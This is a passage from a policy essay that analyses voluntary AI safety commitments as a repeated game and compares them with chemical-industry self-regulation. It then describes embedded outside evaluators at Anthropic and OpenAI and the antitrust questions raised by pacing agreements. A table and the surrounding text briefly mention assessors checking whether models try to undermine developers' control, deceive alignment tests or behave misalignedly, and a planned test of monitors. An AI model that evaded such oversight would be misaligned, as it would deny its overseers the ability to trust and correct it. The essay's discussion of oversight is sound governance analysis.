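In the third row, the least obvious case, outsiders notice breaches as often as in the first, but false accusations nearly halve the value of cooperating, from 20 to about 10.5. Even a company that never cheats would lose the cooperation after ten periods on average, so it has less to lose by cheating. With these numbers, the promise fails once the rate of false accusations, f, exceeds about 4%, or one every 25 periods.

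A vague scope clause lowers p because a company can say its model was never covered, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, and rivals cannot tell whether it cheated. It also raises f because critics may read the clause more broadly than a company that interpreted it in good faith. For example, PauseAI accused Google of explicitly breaking a Seoul commitment whose wording also allowed Google's reading. If vagueness reduced p to 0.4 and raised f to 0.1, the expected loss from a breach would fall to 2.8, barely a quarter of the gain.

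### Forgiveness and a shorter future

Ending cooperation forever is a harsh response to what may be a mistake. Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed a more forgiving arrangement in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, firms in a cartel can't see how much their rivals produce. They see only the market price, which falls when someone cheats but also when demand is weak. If the price drops below an agreed level, every firm competes hard for a fixed time and then returns to cooperating. The firms have to fight these price wars even when nobody has cheated, because otherwise cheating would go unpunished.

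Suppose blame suspends the AI companies' cooperation for T periods instead of ending it. When f = 0, this multiplies the expected loss from a breach by 1 − δᵀ. In the first row of the table, a suspension of 11 periods gives a loss of 9.9, just too little to deter a breach, so the companies would need at least 12 periods, or three years if a period is a quarter. A suspension limits the damage from a false accusation but also weakens the deterrent. It can't make the commitment hold in the third row, where a ten-period suspension reduces the expected loss from 6.6 to about 5.2. Clearer wording would help more, since it can raise p and lower f together.

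Whether companies keep the promise also depends on how far ahead they look. If δ falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the loss that follows cheating in the first row drops from 14.4 to 6.4, and cheating becomes the better choice. A company that expects somebody to win the AI race soon will give later periods little weight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. If rivals share that belief, reciprocity may be weakest when they most need it.

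The model leaves out differences between companies. A company that is behind may gain far more from a breach than the leader would, and the others may not want to retaliate by dropping their own safety tests. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, both players would like to pause, but each fears that the other won't. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to catch it. Better information about rivals could help in the first case, but in the second the laggard would race even if it could verify that the leader had paused.

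Reputation can make up for some of this because it works through people who are not in the race. In his November essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Amodei is an executive describing his own strategy, and Mowshowitz reasonably suggests in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them, so rivals may get a false impression of its value in recruiting.

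### Lessons from chemicals and environmental audits

Other industries have used voluntary commitments for long enough to measure the results. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, chemical companies developed the Responsible Care programme. The main American chemical trade association required its members to participate, but the programme initially had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

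In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical firms between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions that American plants had to report to the government. They found no evidence that the programme made members improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to take part. A weak programme can attract such firms because they benefit from the group's reputation without having to improve.

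The results for ISO 14001 were better. This international standard requires a company to set up a system for managing its effects on the environment and to have an outside auditor certify it. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash examined about 3,700 American facilities and found that certification improved compliance with government regulations. Well-run facilities may be more likely to seek certification, so the researchers used a statistical model that tried to separate this from the effect of certification itself.

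The contrast fits the repeated game, in which outside checks raise p, but it does not isolate the effect of auditing. King and Lenox measured pollution, while Potoski and Prakash measured compliance with the law, and a plant can comply without becoming much cleaner. The certified facilities also faced government inspectors, so ISO 14001 supplemented regulation. An ISO auditor checks how a company manages its environmental effects but does not set a limit on emissions. An AI auditor who only confirms that controls are "operating as intended" would be doing something similar.

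The White House commitments of 2023 resembled the early years of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Scorecards that grade each company separately make it harder for a careless signatory to benefit from a careful one's reputation, but evaluators inside a company can see more than outside graders can.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some AI companies have made reciprocity explicit. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations in the field adopt similar ones. Google has thus given fair warning that it may not accept the burdens of caution alone. OpenAI and Anthropic state conditions in their clauses about competitors, but Google doesn't specify how many companies have to adopt similar protocols, or which ones, so its rivals can't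 tell what they would have to do to keep its promise in force.

In 2026 the discussion moved from individual safeguards to the speed of development. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and Amodei took up the phrase in his essay of 12 September. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
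3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The evaluators were to check whether it followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei thought voluntary standards would work better once evaluators could verify them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In the repeated game, evaluators can raise p by finding breaches that outsiders would miss. They can also lower f by confirming that a wrongly accused company kept its promise.

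*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of Amodei's proposal within hours. Altman said OpenAI would adopt evaluators with employee-like access too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Amodei wanted to slow the improvement of the models themselves, so a company that trained at full speed and delayed its releases would satisfy Musk's version but not Amodei's.

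ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta can delay a model without an industry agreement, but doing so does not commit it to delaying the next one, so it does little to reassure a competitor that would slow down only if Meta did.

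Amodei didn't expect voluntary cooperation to be enough either. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes him calling regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, because it would cover those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

### What evaluators can see at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team the promised access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, but may not share customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

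METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's permission. Anthropic may require redactions only in narrow categories it defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, which helps readers judge a report even when they can't see the redacted passage.

Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission and receive more information than those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. SecureBio does narrow reviews and needs approval to publish its findings.

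Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is harder to reconcile with its own criteria for evaluators. Anthropic states in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with the firm, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a reason to keep a business partner happy. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

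The American Conservative also objects to METR, alleging that it receives some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to that company's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, so the connection is much less direct than Accenture's, but readers of METR's reports should still know about the connection.

### What evaluators can see at OpenAI

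On 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI announced its own programme. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out many of their terms, and two of the organisations published their own accounts.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
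|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control during training, testing or internal use | Six people for four months, with access only to agreed models, periods and claims |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models, to help monitor and debug training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers that run only; a separate test of OpenAI's monitors is planned |
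| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models |

The programme covers training and internal use, which most earlier commitments left out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. Testing the model alone can't reveal those risks.

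But outsiders may learn little about unreleased models, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally and may not publish any results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. If Transluce found a broken promise involving an internal model, the committee could act on it, but rival companies would not know to respond.

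OpenAI also controls much of what its assessors can see and prove. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also report when OpenAI declines to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

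These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Altman set no deadline, so OpenAI could still keep his promise by widening access in 2027. OpenAI and Transluce both intend to do a fuller assessment early that year.

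Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. The Accord calls for independent assessment but not for employee-like access, so OpenAI was judging itself by the easier promise. Mowshowitz also doubts Goodfire's independence, because its role looks to him like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

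It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI. Altman's immediate reply suggests that it had some effect, but other pressures may have contributed. OpenAI then signed the Accord, and California sued it over safety in the week it announced the assessors, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Reciprocity in the strict sense probably played a small part. Anthropic promised access regardless of what its rivals did, and expelling METR because OpenAI gave its assessors less access would not improve safety. Reputation is a more plausible incentive, because a company would be embarrassed to offer less than a competitor.

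### How far companies may agree to slow down

Competition law treats Amodei's first two steps differently. A company can invite evaluators or delay its own model without an agreement with rivals. A joint limit on the pace of development is riskier under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could view such a limit as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing legal protections, including a law that treats joint research more leniently, would only partly protect the companies involved.

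A good motive might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, because the Sherman Act does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could argue that limiting dangerous training is different from banning price competition, but they would be taking a considerable risk.

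Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies questioned whether one would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is understandable, since Green and Porter designed their model to explain how cartels keep prices high, and the same model explains how companies might keep a safety promise. A waiver limited to specified safety measures, with a government official present and a public record of what the companies agreed, would be easier to defend than general permission to coordinate.

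By 20 September four consumers had filed the first lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which develops Musk's Grok models, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The consumers have to show that the companies made an agreement, and several executives' praise for different versions of an essay is weak evidence of one. A precise pact with a common speed limit would be much easier to verify, but it would also give plaintiffs better evidence.

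Competition law is less of an obstacle to retaliation, because a company that speeds up its own work after another breaks a promise is simply competing. The legal risk lies mainly in companies agreeing beforehand how fast each may go. Shared definitions of a frontier model or a reportable incident would make breaches easier to recognise. They would also carry less legal risk than an agreed limit on pace, provided that companies did not use them to exclude smaller rivals.
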